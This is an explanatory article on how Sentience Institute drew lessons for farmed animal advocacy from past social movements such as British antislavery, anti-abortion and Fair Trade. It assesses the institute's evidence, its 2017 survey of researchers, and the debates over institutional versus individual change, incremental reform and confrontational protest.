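# What Sentience Institute concluded from the history of social movements

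## What did Sentience Institute ask, and how did it weigh the answers?

Sentience Institute (SI) is a small non-profit think tank that studies how societies come to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese, who later published as Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis, founded it in June 2017. It works in effective animal advocacy, a field that tries to find, using evidence and reasoning, how to help animals most with limited resources. In much of its early work, SI looked for guidance in the history of other causes, such as the campaigns against slavery, abortion and the death penalty.

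Two documents collect the results. In June 2017, Sentience Institute (SI) published *Summary of Evidence for Foundational Questions in Effective Animal Advocacy* (the Summary), a list of arguments that its staff later updated. In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, Jamie Harris (2021) compared SI's five finished case studies of social movements with several by other researchers.

Sentience Institute calls its goal moral circle expansion. According to its *FAQ*, the moral circle is the set of beings that receive moral consideration, for instance through protection in a society's laws. The earliest known use of the image is in the historian William Lecky's *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869). Lecky thought human morals had a natural history, in which the circle of "benevolent affections" took in more and more individuals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised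 the term with *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he explained the growth by kin selection, the evolved tendency to favour relatives, and by people's ability to extend their concern further through reasoning.

The founders focused mainly on the far future because they thought vastly more sentient beings could live then than now, which made the long-run effects of present actions the most important. Whether those beings fare well may depend on whether the societies of the time include them in the moral circle. Farmed animals are outside that circle today, and advocates can already act on their behalf. Sentience Institute (SI) thought that success for farmed animals could spread to other beings through a "secondary transfer effect" or by building momentum. Much of the case for studying farmed animal advocacy to help future beings depends on this possibility, and SI claimed only that it "could"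 happen. Ladak (2021), in *2021 End of Year Summary*, also gave the more common reasons that the cause was important, tractable and neglected. SI added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020.

Sentience Institute studied past movements to fill a gap in the other evidence. An experiment can isolate one variable, but experimenters rarely follow people for years or observe how they influence one another in groups, and large social changes seem to depend on both long-term effects and group influence.

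### A ledger without a total

Sentience Institute (SI) calls a question foundational if its answer affects many interventions at once. For example, whether to target institutions or individuals affects leaflets, advertisements and lobbying. The Summary covers fourteen such debates. For most, SI listed the arguments for each side and, where needed, a group headed "unclear direction". For instance, confrontational protest seems to polarise its audience, but some advocates think polarisation drives change and others think it stalls a movement, so SI listed this point under "unclear direction".

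Sentience Institute (SI) deliberately set a low bar for including items in its list of evidence. It counts as evidence any information that makes one empirical hypothesis more likely than the alternative. An observation *E* favours hypothesis *H* over its rival *H′* whenever P(*E* | *H*) is greater than P(*E* | *H′*), however small the difference. This definition determines which hypothesis an item supports but not how strongly, so an anecdote and a randomised trial can each take up one line. SI hoped that researchers would eventually attach their own numerical weights, but the list has none. It has seventeen lines of evidence that welfare reforms create momentum for further change and eight that they create complacency, but these counts don't show which view is better supported.

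SI's staff placed each item on the side they expected a significant majority of researchers in the field to agree it supported. They never asked those researchers about the items individually.

In every debate, SI asked which approach is best on the margin, for example where a new donation of $1,000 to the movement would do the most good. Someone who thinks a movement needs both protests and quiet negotiation can still answer by saying which is in shorter supply. The answers therefore depend on how advocates were dividing their money and effort at the time, and a later shift in spending could reverse an answer even if the underlying facts stayed the same.

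### How a historical case becomes a line

The campaign against British slavery shows the process from start to finish. Parliament abolished the transatlantic slave trade in 1807. In 1823 campaigners began pressing for moderate improvements in the treatment of enslaved people, with the declared aim of gradual emancipation. The improvements did little. Women in the movement began pushing for immediate emancipation in 1826, younger advocates took up the demand in 1830, and Parliament passed emancipation in 1833.

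Anthis and Anthis (2017) concluded from this sequence, in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, that smaller reforms probably cause more momentum than complacency, at least if advocates present them as steps towards ending the institution, advocates do not exaggerate the benefit to the victims, and the industry fails to carry the reforms out fully. Sentience Institute then listed this conclusion, with all three conditions, under "Arguments for momentum", and gave an 11-hour limit on the slave's working day as the example. Footnotes quote the case study. For the neighbouring claim that public frustration with failed regulation led to abolition, they quote the historian Caroline Quarrier Spence on the view among officials by 1830 that the programme of improvement had failed. Sentience Institute lists the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 separately, with the caveat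 that the success of a major reform is weaker evidence about small ones.

SI deserves credit for keeping the conditions when it transferred the lesson, because they limit it severely. Advocates control only the first two. The third depends on the industry, and this history provides no evidence about reforms that companies honour in full.

The same movement also provides evidence in eight other debates, including those on messaging, political alliances, consumer boycotts and public demonstrations. This evidence all comes from one country's experience, and largely from one reading of it, so it is less independent than it looks when each debate is read separately. Anthis and Anthis relied chiefly on one book, Adam Hochschild's *Bury the Chains*, supplemented by other histories and parliamentary records. An error in interpreting this history could affect nine of the fourteen debates.

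### Where history ranks as evidence

In the last debate in the Summary, Sentience Institute compared four kinds of evidence: randomised controlled trials within animal advocacy; "external findings", mostly from psychology and other social sciences; intuition, speculation and anecdote, taken together; and the record of social movements. It ranked them on four criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Kind of evidence | Range of outcomes covered | Closeness to the context of use | Isolation of the variable | Sample size |
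|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in animal advocacy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| External findings | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Intuition, speculation, anecdote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Social movements | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Movement history ties for first on range of outcomes. A historian of the children's rights movement of the 1800s can look at labour laws a century later, whereas a trial of an online advertisement usually ends by asking people a few weeks later what they ate. History ranks last on sample size, because there are few movements to study and researchers had studied even fewer closely.

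In the table, movement history ties with intuition, speculation and anecdote on two criteria and ranks below them on the other two. Yet when Sentience Institute (SI) asked researchers how useful the existing evidence of each kind was, movement history got the highest average of the four (5.9 out of 10) and intuition the lowest (4.3). One possible explanation is that the first column hides a large difference, since ranks don't show how far apart first and second place are. SI also conceded that it was unsure where speculation belonged on that criterion, and a person's hunch about a campaign's effects after fifty years may well come from half-remembered history. Still, the table alone doesn't explain why SI invested so heavily in case studies.

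### The survey of June 2017

Because the evidence does not settle these questions on its own, SI asked other people to weigh it. *Effective Animal Advocacy Researcher Survey June 2017* (Anthis 2017) reports their answers. SI sent questions to the 21 people its staff thought had considered these issues most thoroughly, and 15 replied. Most worked professionally in research on effective altruism (the wider effort to do the most good with given resources) or on animal advocacy; the rest led non-profits and often helped with research. Five withheld their names from their answers, usually to separate their own views from their employers'.

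Respondents rated each debate from 0, which favoured the first approach, to 10, which favoured the second, with 5 meaning that the two were equally effective on the margin. Sentience Institute asked them to imagine an anonymous gift of $1,000, to assume that some organisation could use it for any given tactic, and to judge each tactic by its best versions. Someone who disliked most confrontational activism but admired large marches would therefore answer in favour of confrontation.

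Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer, and SI used these ratings as weights. The ratings were relative, and a 5 meant the average confidence across all respondents and questions. Someone only 55% sure of each of their views could therefore correctly enter a 9 if the other respondents seemed to know less.

| Debate (0 = first option, 10 = second) | Unweighted mean | Confidence-weighted mean | 80% agreement? |
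|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional vs individual focus | 2.3 | 2.0 | Yes, institutional |
| Momentum vs complacency from welfare reforms | 2.3 | 1.9 | Yes, momentum |
| Less vs more animal messaging | 7.3 | 7.6 | Yes, more |
| Confrontation vs nonconfrontation | 6.0 | 6.1 | No |
| Influencers vs general public | 4.2 | 4.3 | No |
| Social change vs food technology | 5.0 | 5.4 | No |

Of the twenty questions in the full results, only the three marked "Yes" reached 80% agreement, or at least twelve of the fifteen people. Agreement meant that a position seemed "most compelling given the current evidence", but Sentience Institute cautioned that this did not make the position highly likely to be correct.

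Weighting the answers by self-rated confidence moved the average further from 5 on nineteen of the twenty questions, all except the one on influencers versus the general public. So the more confident respondents tended to hold more extreme views. They may have known more, or they may have been too sure of themselves, in which case the weighting gave extra influence to overconfident people, as Anthis had warned it might. The averages cannot show which explanation is right.

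### Agreement as an argument

A more serious difficulty is that SI might, as Anthis acknowledged, have unintentionally picked respondents who shared its views. The staff had considered first surveying researchers to ask them to name the experts, but dropped the idea because it would take up everyone's time for little benefit. Six months later, Kelly Anthis (2017) added in *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support* that people in so small a community often base their opinions on one another's, so the fifteen answers were not fully independent.

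Sentience Institute (SI) nevertheless counted the researchers' agreement as evidence. Its final argument for an institutional focus is that a significant majority of researchers favour one, and its final argument for momentum is of the same kind. SI's broad definition of evidence allows this, since the opinion of informed people does make a claim somewhat more likely. The agreement is most useful to the reader Anthis had in mind, an advocate with no time to read the 9,000-word Summary and the literature behind it. For a reader who has gone through the other arguments, it counts much of the same material twice, because the respondents formed their views partly from those arguments. It adds only what they knew beyond them. SI did warn that researchers who had worked on welfare reforms might lean towards momentum out of optimism or attachment to the status quo.

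SI's claims about agreement began as its staff's best guesses, before the survey was run. The survey then supported those guesses on the three main questions, which could mean that the staff understood their field well, or that they surveyed the part of it they were already familiar with. Their guess was less accurate on a smaller point. The Summary says researchers prefer arguments based on human health to environmental ones, but respondents scored the two almost identically, with environmental arguments a tenth of a point higher.

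### What came after the survey

SI had not finished any of its five movement case studies when the fifteen gave their answers. The British antislavery study came out on 1 December 2017, and *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (Harris, 2019) followed on 26 November 2019. *2020 End of Year Summary* (Jacy Reese Anthis, 2020) lists two more published that year, on the US anti-death penalty and prisoners' rights movements. The fifth, *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (Harris, 2021), came out on 1 April 2021. SI also ran a parallel series on the adoption of new technologies, with studies of nuclear power in France, genetically modified food and biofuels.

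The case studies could thus have tested the 2017 consensus. Kelly Anthis wrote that the first one had mostly confirmed what its authors already thought, as they had expected, and she counted this against the value of similar research. She had begun working on it in late 2016, before SI existed, so the founders had this history in mind when they drew up the debates and chose the respondents.

Later studies had less chance to change the Summary's lists of evidence. Sentience Institute's *2019 End of Year Summary* (2019) promised an update of the Summary for early 2020, and Anthis recorded one that year, the latest on record. The updated text draws on the antislavery and anti-abortion studies but cites none of the other three, and it still relies on the June 2017 survey for the level of agreement among researchers. The omission matters most for the debate on welfare reforms. In the same 2020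 review, Anthis reported that the death penalty and prisoners' rights studies provide evidence that incremental improvements can discourage fundamental ones, but this finding is not among the eight points listed for complacency.

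## Should a movement try to change institutions or individuals?

Sentience Institute's firmest advice is that the farmed animal movement should spend less on changing diets one person at a time and more on changing laws, companies and social norms. At least 80% of the researchers in Anthis's 2017 survey already favoured this. In late 2018, Reese's *3 Big Changes We Need in the Farmed Animal Movement* recommended that advocates move over half of the resources they were using for individual change to institutional change. He meant to be provocative, because the institute had met so little resistance that he suspected it was stating its conclusions too mildly.

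### What counts as institutional

SI applies the distinction to both messages and tactics. "Go vegan" is an individual message and "end animal farming" an institutional one. Leaflets promoting vegetarian diets are an individual tactic, while campaigns aimed at companies are an institutional one. Harris (2020), in *Which Institutional Tactics can Animal Advocates use?*, defined institutions broadly to include governments, businesses, communities and the norms of everyday life. The tactics he listed ranged from lobbying and lawsuits to meat taxes, school curricula and research on cultured meat, which is real meat grown from animal cells.

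Many tactics reach institutions through individuals, and these are hard to classify. For example, advertisements asking Californians to vote for a ban on cages have to win over voters one at a time, but SI counts such a campaign as institutional because it aims at a law. Reese would even have kept diet advice on the last page of a leaflet, next to invitations to join a protest or sign a petition. Faunalytics, a non-profit that does research for animal advocates, treats votes, petitions and donations as individual behaviour. Its writer came to think that this difference in definitions might explain most of his disagreement with SI. SI objects specifically to making personal diet change the movement's main request, rather than to every appeal to individuals.

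### Boycotts with and without a bill

The closest parallel to veganism that Sentience Institute found is the free produce movement in the United States, whose members refused to buy anything produced by enslaved people. In 1831 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called complete abstinence from such goods every individual's duty. By 1847 he thought the campaign was "wasting time" and gave abstainers an excuse to do nothing more for enslaved people because they were already doing so much. American abolitionists turned to politics instead. However, in a passage that Sentience Institute quotes, Kelly Anthis (then Kelly Witwicki) allowed that Quaker abstinence may have failed mainly because Quakers had little influence in society, so the strategy may not be entirely to blame.

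After the House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against abolishing the slave trade in 1791, British campaigners asked people to give up West Indian sugar. Only about 4–6% of the population did so, but sales fell by up to half at one point because sugar was a luxury bought mostly by wealthy households. Women, who had few other ways to take part in politics, led much of the effort. The boycott may have helped bring about the Commons' 1792 vote for gradual abolition. It was brief, concerned one product, and displaced little if any political work.

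SI concluded that consumer action works best in support of an institutional campaign. The two boycotts are consistent with this, but they also differed in country, length and how much they asked people to give up, so it is unclear which difference mattered. More recent campaigns provide some independent support. Lewis Bollard and Persis Eskander, whom SI also quotes, observed that three decades of anti-fur activism had barely changed US public opinion, while a decade of campaigns aimed at retailers and designers had won 1,017 fur-free pledges. In Europe, activists pressed food retailers to drop genetically modified ingredients. The British supermarket chain Iceland Foods agreed in 1998, and several competitors followed.

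The Fair Trade movement, which certifies goods such as coffee and chocolate, shows that awareness alone can achieve little. Marketing seems to have made many people aware of the label and given them a good opinion of it, but Harris found no widespread change in what they bought, and certified goods remain a small share of world trade. Similarly, some survey and experimental evidence suggests that anti-abortion work aimed at individual women's decisions has little or no effect, and Harris thought it unlikely that grassroots and direct action had contributed much to the modest fall in US abortions since the 1980s.

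Campaigns against smoking targeted individuals and succeeded, which Reese accepted as weak evidence against his view. He replied that people who stop smoking mainly help themselves, whereas people who stop eating meat are asked to do it for someone else. That reply does not explain recycling, which mostly benefits others. Most Americans recycle at least occasionally, including many who care little about the environment. But recycling is much easier for a household than changing its diet, and the US government helped promote it.

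SI's broadest historical claim is that few if any movements have succeeded by concentrating on individual change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few movements have tried. SI describes the farmed animal movement's focus on consumers as virtually unprecedented. This limited record is a reason for caution about diet campaigns, but it doesn't show how well institutional campaigns would do instead.

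### What people support and what they buy

A second argument for targeting institutions is that advocates should ask for a rule if the public will support it but won't follow it voluntarily. According to Reese, about 2% of US adults strictly follow a vegetarian diet, yet in a 2017 SI poll 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% supported a ban on animal farming. Similarly, more than 70% of people supported cage-free policies in surveys, but cage-free hens made up about 6% of the US laying flock before the wave of company pledges in 2016.

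*Institutional Change and the Limitations of Consumer Activism* (Anthis, 2020) made this case in the academic journal *Palgrave Communications* and offered two possible explanations for the gap. One is that a vegetarian diet is easier to keep when everyone around you keeps it too, so a person can sensibly support a general change without being willing to go first. The other is that people may think of their own meals when someone proposes vegetarianism but of other people's meals when someone proposes a ban. The second explanation would be bad for advocates, because an opposition campaign would quickly remind voters that a ban would affect their own meals too.

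Later polling suggests the same. In 2022 researchers told 2,698 Americans that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, gave them an argument on each side, and asked them to explain their answers. About 16% supported the proposal. Support looks much firmer for welfare reforms, because majorities have repeatedly voted for them. So the polls justify asking for a cage ban more than asking for an end to slaughter.

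The 2020 paper also drew on psychology. People feel moral outrage at what others do, so blaming an industry can arouse it, whereas blaming listeners for their own meals makes them defensive. Institutional messages also add social pressure by implying that many people are acting together. Anthis considered moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, and found that it favoured neither side. Faunalytics objected that the psychological evidence was so general that someone could argue the opposite by choosing other theories.

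Anthis presented the paper as a conceptual analysis with an initial case study. The movement was too young to have long-term results, and researchers had tested few of its messages in experiments. Anthis said he was guessing when he estimated that about 90% of activists' messaging was aimed at individuals and that 30% would be better.

### Laws ahead of opinion

Harris returned to the question in *Key Lessons* in 2021 with more movements to compare. He began with the uneven spending of the largest US farmed animal organisations, which in 2016 put 46% of their resources into influencing public opinion and individual diets, and 7% into policy and law. These figures can show that legislative work was neglected, but not that it would have achieved more. The 46% also combines two activities that SI distinguishes in its argument, since changing public opinion can be a step towards changing a law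 or a norm.

Part of the case for spending more on law was that laws can change before the behaviour they regulate, though advocates often assume that people must change their habits first. Harris found evidence of laws changing first in the antislavery and anti-abortion movements.

Laws can also change before public opinion does. In 1990–92 at least 61% of people in every US state supported capital punishment, but Harris noted that twelve states had no death penalty laws or very limited ones. Many other countries abolished executions against the wishes of most of their citizens. On abortion, he cited the economists Marshall Medoff and Christopher Dennis, who found that Republican control of a state's government predicted extra regulation of abortion clinics, while public attitudes to abortion did not. But voters had chosen those governments, so public opinion may still have influenced regulation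 through elections.

Based on cases like these, Harris advised advocates to look for chances to bypass public opinion and appeal directly to decision-makers. He qualified this by saying that unpopular laws are easier to pass and keep where citizens can't easily force a referendum, and that politicians pay less attention to the public on technical subjects, such as food labels, than on moral ones, such as a ban on factory farming. The advice therefore suits minor regulation better than SI's larger goals.

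Readers questioned Harris about this when Sentience Institute posted the synthesis on the Effective Altruism Forum. A campaigner from the protest group Animal Rebellion feared that advocates would succeed on technical issues and then get stuck on moral ones. Harris guessed that they could keep making progress without broad support, partly because opinion often moves towards a policy once it is in force. He also cited evidence that opinion sometimes moves the other way, and warned that a movement unprepared to defend a radical law could end up worse off. Another reader pointed out that the farming industry has far more political power than its critics and is better able to push through unpopular laws. Harris conceded that this might be generally true for now. He could still imagine advocates succeeding out of the public eye, for instance by steering research money towards alternatives to meat,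 or later if elite opinion shifted as it had on the death penalty in Europe.

He still saw a place for work on individuals. Among the movements he scored, those that were more successful at changing institutions also tended to be more successful at changing personal behaviour, and Fair Trade shoppers were more likely than others to take part in other activism. He wanted diet campaigns to build on this by following up and recruiting people who complete a vegan pledge, and by favouring mainstream consumers over people who are already nearly vegan. When a leaflet has room for several requests, he would put joining an institutional campaign ahead of changing one's diet.

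### The trouble with corporate campaigns

Among the movements Harris compared, the more successful ones had made less use of corporate campaigns and negotiations. The antislavery and children's rights movements used them little, while the less successful anti-abortion and Fair Trade movements used them relatively more. In a footnote, Harris called this weak evidence against SI's view that institutional change is more effective, because corporate campaigns are among the most common institutional tactics. They were also the farmed animal movement's main institutional tactic.

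A reader of the forum post suggested that the pattern might reflect when the movements took place. Antislavery and children's rights are older causes, and corporations have more political influence now. Winning over companies first might now stop them from fighting a law later, or even lead them to support one that binds their competitors. Harris agreed. He had not compared trends over time and doubted there was enough information to do so. He told Sentience Institute's readers that the finding had changed his views on corporate campaigns only "a little".

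Harris had some reason not to change his position, since several research organisations had separately judged corporate welfare campaigns highly cost-effective over short periods. But the same doubt about period applies to a correlation he did use. He found that successful movements spent more on education and changing attitudes, and two of his three examples were again antislavery and children's rights. That correlation is also awkward for SI, because it makes the 46% look less like a mistake. Harris suggested that education might work by mobilising supporters rather than converting the public.

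He recommended spreading institutional work across more tactics, since each probably has some easy wins that a movement would miss by relying on only one. For example, companies more readily give up a product that brings in little of their profit, and the antislavery and anti-death penalty movements won their first laws in places where those practices were not in regular use.

### The case for keeping individuals in view

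Faunalytics made the fullest defence of individual work, in about 2019. It welcomed institutional campaigns but expected them to meet more resistance as their demands grew. Cage-free barns cost more to run, and a producer who converts can lose business to one who doesn't if shoppers don't care about the difference. Companies might then delay or abandon their pledges. In 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators had subjectively estimated that about 53% of companies would follow through. Walmart had made its cage-free pledge conditional on supply, affordability and customer demand.

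A critic replied that shoppers often don't get to choose. When a restaurant chain or a whole state goes cage-free, people either buy those eggs or go without, and few will drive for hours to save a little money. The critic added that a farmer who had paid to remove cages was unlikely to pay again to put them back. Faunalytics' writer accepted this last point and said he was more worried about conversions that stopped halfway. He also noted that Proposition 12, California's 2018 ballot measure on farm animal confinement, passed only because individuals voted for it.

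The point about voters is consistent with SI's view, since SI already counts such a campaign as institutional. The point about shoppers conflicts with SI's view. It applies most to voluntary pledges, which a company can drop when sales disappoint, and much less to laws that bind every seller.

### Evidence from 2025

Recent trials support SI's doubts about diet persuasion better than they support its confidence in institutional change. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) pooled randomised trials of 112 interventions on about 87,000 people. All the trials measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. The average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations. If consumption followed a bell curve, a typical person who received the intervention would eat less meat and other animal products than about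 53% of the people who did not. Efforts to cut only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but people may have replaced beef with chicken, which would cause more animals to suffer.

The study's quality and its mix of interventions both complicate the result. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025) reported that both commissioned reviewers were critical on the whole. One of the reviews, *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (Jan, 2025), praised the open data and code but found poor handling of missing data, too much guesswork in coding the effects and no serious assessment of bias. Some of the 112 interventions also changed the setting in which people chose their food. SI counts persuading a canteen or a legislature to adopt such "nudges" as institutional work, so the small average partly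 reflects the effect of mild institutional measures.

In the French trial reported in *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, researchers asked university students to pledge to eat less meat for a month and compared them with students on a waiting list. The pledge group cut back more during the month. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount, so the pledge group's lasting reduction couldn't be attributed to the pledge.

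The most direct comparison of institutional and individual measures still comes from public health. Harris's review found that price changes, incentives and bans had larger effects than most work with individuals or small groups. Harris's middle estimate was that a 10% rise in the price of an unhealthy product cut consumption by 6%. That is the effect of a tax already in force. An advocate with $1,000 to spend also needs to know how likely a campaign is to win the tax, which studies of prices don't measure.

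Meat-free days in canteens are easier to win, and institutions in more than 40 countries have adopted them. *Meat-Free Day Reduces Greenhouse Gas Emissions but Poses Challenges for Customer Retention* (Russo, Gligorić and Moreau, 2025) used sales records to test the policy and found that it lowered campus canteens' emissions but drove some customers away. The paper recommended pairing the policy with efforts to keep those customers. This is close to what Faunalytics feared. When only one seller changes, people who want meat can eat elsewhere.

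## Do partial reforms and confrontation help or hinder larger change?

Most of the institutional changes that animal advocates can win soon are partial. A cage ban, for example, improves hens' lives but leaves egg farming in place. Advocates call such changes incremental reforms, and have long disagreed about whether they create momentum (making further change more likely) or complacency (making it less likely).

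### Why a reform might help or hurt

Sentience Institute listed several ways a reform could build momentum. People who see their society protecting farmed animals may come to see concern for animals as part of their culture, and then be more outraged when they learn how animals still live on "humane" farms. Campaigners make contacts in companies and the press that they can use again. Reforms also tend to raise the industry's costs, since companies would probably make a profitable change without pressure. Even a disappointing reform might help. If companies refuse to go further, the public may demand laws, and if the laws fail too, people may decide that only abolition will work.

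But reforms may also lead shoppers to believe the problem is solved and eat meat with a clearer conscience. In SI's 2017 poll, 75% of US adults said they usually bought products from animals "treated humanely", although fewer than 1% of US farmed animals lived outside factory farms. The poll shows how easily people believe their food is humane, but not that reforms cause this belief. Companies that have won good publicity with a cheap change may resist an expensive one, and they can donate to their critics to soften the opposition. Asking for better farms may also suggest that animal farming will always exist.

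Sentience Institute conceded that its arguments for momentum apply better to further welfare reforms than to reducing the number of animals people eat, so both sides of the debate could be right. In 2015 and 2016, cage-free pledges in the US soon led to commitments about killing male chicks and about chickens raised for meat, but these were all welfare reforms. Media coverage before California's 2008 vote on farm animal confinement, Proposition 2, was associated with more demand for cage-free eggs and less for caged ones, but total demand for eggs did not fall.

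There is little direct evidence that welfare reforms make people complacent. Jo Anderson, whom SI cites, analysed 1,617 social media comments on corporate welfare announcements and found three that explicitly called the reforms sufficient. However, of the 127 comments that welcomed the switch to cage-free eggs, only 15 also called for more. Anderson thought the other 112 commenters might be satisfied for now, but saw no sign that they would resist further reform. In an online experiment by Mercy For Animals, people who read about a welfare reform were more likely than a control group to say they would eat fewer animal products. This result is based on stated intentions, and Mercy For Animals campaigns for such reforms.

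### Movements that won in steps

British antislavery campaigners attacked the slave trade before slavery itself because they thought ending the trade would be easier for the public to accept and would significantly curtail slavery. Anthis and Anthis advised animal advocates to likewise look for a major law that is easier to accept than ending animal farming but would still shrink it considerably.

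Ending the slave trade did not prevent emancipation, but the sixteen-year lull before the next campaign makes the history harder to interpret. A sceptic could take the lull as a sign of complacency, and one country's history is not enough to tell whether emancipation would have come sooner if the trade had not been abolished first.

The smaller reforms that followed, such as the 11-hour working day, seem to have helped bring about larger change because they failed. This is why the last of SI's three conditions was that the industry does not fully comply. Animal advocates could hardly plan for that, because the hens would have to go without the improvements.

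European campaigns against genetically modified food are a more encouraging example, because the concessions were real. Retailers and regulators made concessions throughout the 1990s, yet opposition kept growing. Between 1996 and 1999 it rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain, and the EU eventually imposed a moratorium on the crops. US activists won fewer concessions and no moratorium, and the US public was less hostile to the technology. Sentience Institute counted this as evidence that concessions build momentum. It is good evidence that concessions did not calm people down, but growing opposition may have caused the concessions rather than the other way round.

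US opponents of abortion won many small restrictions from the 1990s onwards, and in 2018 and 2019 several states passed "heartbeat" laws, which ban abortion once a heartbeat can be detected. SI, which studied the movement's strategy without judging its goals, thought in 2019 that it faced political deadlock. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion nationwide. In *What the Pro-Choice Movement Can Learn From Those Who Overturned Roe*, Littlefield (2026) called the movement "methodical and radical at the same time". Its success makes it harder to argue that small gains reduce a movement's ambition, but doesn't show that the small restrictions led to the ruling, since new judges had also joined the Court.

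### Reforms with side effects

By 2021, SI was paying more attention to the side effects of reforms. Harris cited the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws from the American Law Institute. Its drafters seem to have intended it to fundamentally challenge the death penalty, but states widely used it to introduce and defend new death penalty laws that could survive legal restrictions. Lawsuits over conditions in US prisons may have encouraged the authorities to build more prisons and expand the bureaucracy that ran them. Working with mainstream companies seems to have lowered Fair Trade organisations' certification standards.

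In the first two cases, the institution that reformers were criticising may have ended up stronger, a danger that polls or social media comments would not reveal. None of the cases depends on the public becoming complacent.

Harris also worried that reforms distract advocates from larger trends. US prisoners' rights campaigners won small improvements while the number of prisoners grew and punishments became harsher, though he was unsure whether the campaigners could have done anything about this. He feared that rapid growth in insect farming could cause enough suffering to outweigh all the welfare gains the animal movement had won. He recommended that advocates watch for such shifts and be ready to change tactics. He also recommended that they avoid presenting a reform as the solution, for instance with idyllic pictures of animals in improved conditions.

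One reader took this as an argument against incremental reform. Harris replied that he did not think the average successful reform did more harm than good, only that advocates should try to reduce the risks. He had also said in a footnote that the evidence as a whole still suggested that reforms build momentum for larger change. So SI still favoured reform, but it had become more interested in how to design reforms than in whether to pursue them.

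Demanding immediate abolition also has risks. Some US states abolished the death penalty early in the twentieth century, then brought it back and never abolished it again. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, but the ruling provoked a large backlash and the victory was temporary. Harris concluded that premature abolition may damage a movement's chances of lasting success.

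### The abolitionist objection

Some advocates reject welfare reforms on principle. Project Phoenix UK's *Have we lost our nerve as a movement?* points out that Olaudah Equiano, Mary Prince and Frederick Douglass, who had all been enslaved, wanted freedom, not "ethical" slavery. On this view, animals don't want bigger cages either. Advocates who seek only welfare reforms may end up defending the system they oppose.

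This is partly a moral claim, so evidence that negotiating works won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to negotiate over the terms of exploitation. As a claim about strategy, it is closer to SI's position than it looks, because SI also wanted advocates to present reforms as steps towards abolition rather than as ends in themselves. The British history partly supports both sides, since campaigners first asked for improvements but won only after demanding immediate abolition.

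Whether a reform counts as partial also depends on the goal. Another reader suggested that a regional ban on factory farming would be a small step towards ending all animal farming but a large one towards ending factory farming. If factory farming causes most of the suffering, such a ban could be worth winning even if it made total abolition less likely. Harris broadly agreed and wanted more resources to go to radical campaigns of this kind.

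The same reader suggested that welfare reforms might have an advantage other movements lacked, because they make meat and eggs more expensive, which helps plant-based and cultured products compete on price. Harris answered that other movements had similar effects, since restrictions on clinics make abortions more expensive and restrictions on lethal injection raise the cost of executions. The reader replied that people's views on abortion and execution don't depend much on price, whereas many shoppers would switch to a substitute that cost no more than meat. Harris was inclined to accept the point about abortion and execution.

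The reader had the better argument about the difference, but may have overestimated how many people would switch. Sentience Institute cites a choice experiment with more than 1,800 US consumers, in which 72% of those who picked a product chose farmed beef when prices were equal. A majority still chose it when the alternatives cost half as much. Survey answers may not match what shoppers later buy, but this evidence suggests that a modest rise in the price of meat would not by itself lead many people to switch.

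### What confrontation has achieved

Sentience Institute judged how confrontational a tactic is by how uncomfortable it makes its audience, how much it disrupts their routine, and how much anger or other emotion it arouses. The researchers it surveyed in 2017 disagreed on whether animal advocates should use more confrontation.

The history of the best-known movements seems to support confrontation. Suffragists from the National Woman's Party picketed, went to jail and demanded recognition as political prisoners, and the US ratified women's suffrage in 1920. Civil rights protesters held sit-ins and marches before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. After police attacked demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most urgent issue rose sharply. The American Anti-Slavery Society, which mobs regularly attacked, grew to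 250,000 members between 1833 and 1838.

The antislavery example is weaker than the other two because confrontation may have helped recruit people without helping to free anyone. Harris noted that membership grew quickly, but that US campaigners won nothing for enslaved people until they changed their approach, and that their eventual success owed a great deal to the Civil War.

British antislavery campaigners largely avoided confrontation. Benjamin Lay, an early Quaker opponent of slavery, staged dramatic protests and was ostracised for them. The movement later won abolition of the slave trade, apparently without public demonstrations, and used street theatre only when support for emancipation was at its height. Anthis and Anthis concluded that dramatic protest "might not be effective" before the public broadly supports the specific goal. But enslaved people in the colonies were confronting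 slavery far more directly. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, the Demerara uprising of the 1820s failed at the time but eventually made British attitudes more favourable to emancipation. The polite campaign in Britain was therefore only part of the pressure to end slavery. Farmed animals depend on human allies and cannot add the kind of pressure that enslaved people did.

Confrontation can quickly exhaust a movement, as it did Operation Rescue, a US group that blockaded abortion clinics. Its "Siege of Atlanta" brought publicity and resources. But within a year, blockades fell from 201 to 34 and arrests from 12,358 to 1,363, as courts imposed longer sentences and ordinary members dropped out. In St. Louis, four activists received jail terms of 225 to 314 days, and almost two years passed before another group formed.

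Sentience Institute cites a paper which estimated that each anti-abortion protest reported in *The New York Times* between 1985 and 1989 reduced public support for the movement by more than one percentage point. Yet a steep rise in harassment and picketing from 2015 to 2018 had no noticeable effect on opinion. Another analysis linked some kinds of harassment to a small fall in the supply of abortions, though the results were only marginally significant. A tactic could therefore hurt a movement's reputation while achieving its immediate aim. Something similar may be true of protests against food companies. The Humane League, an animal advocacy group, reported that one company conceded two days after the first protest against it, following months of unsuccessful campaigning.

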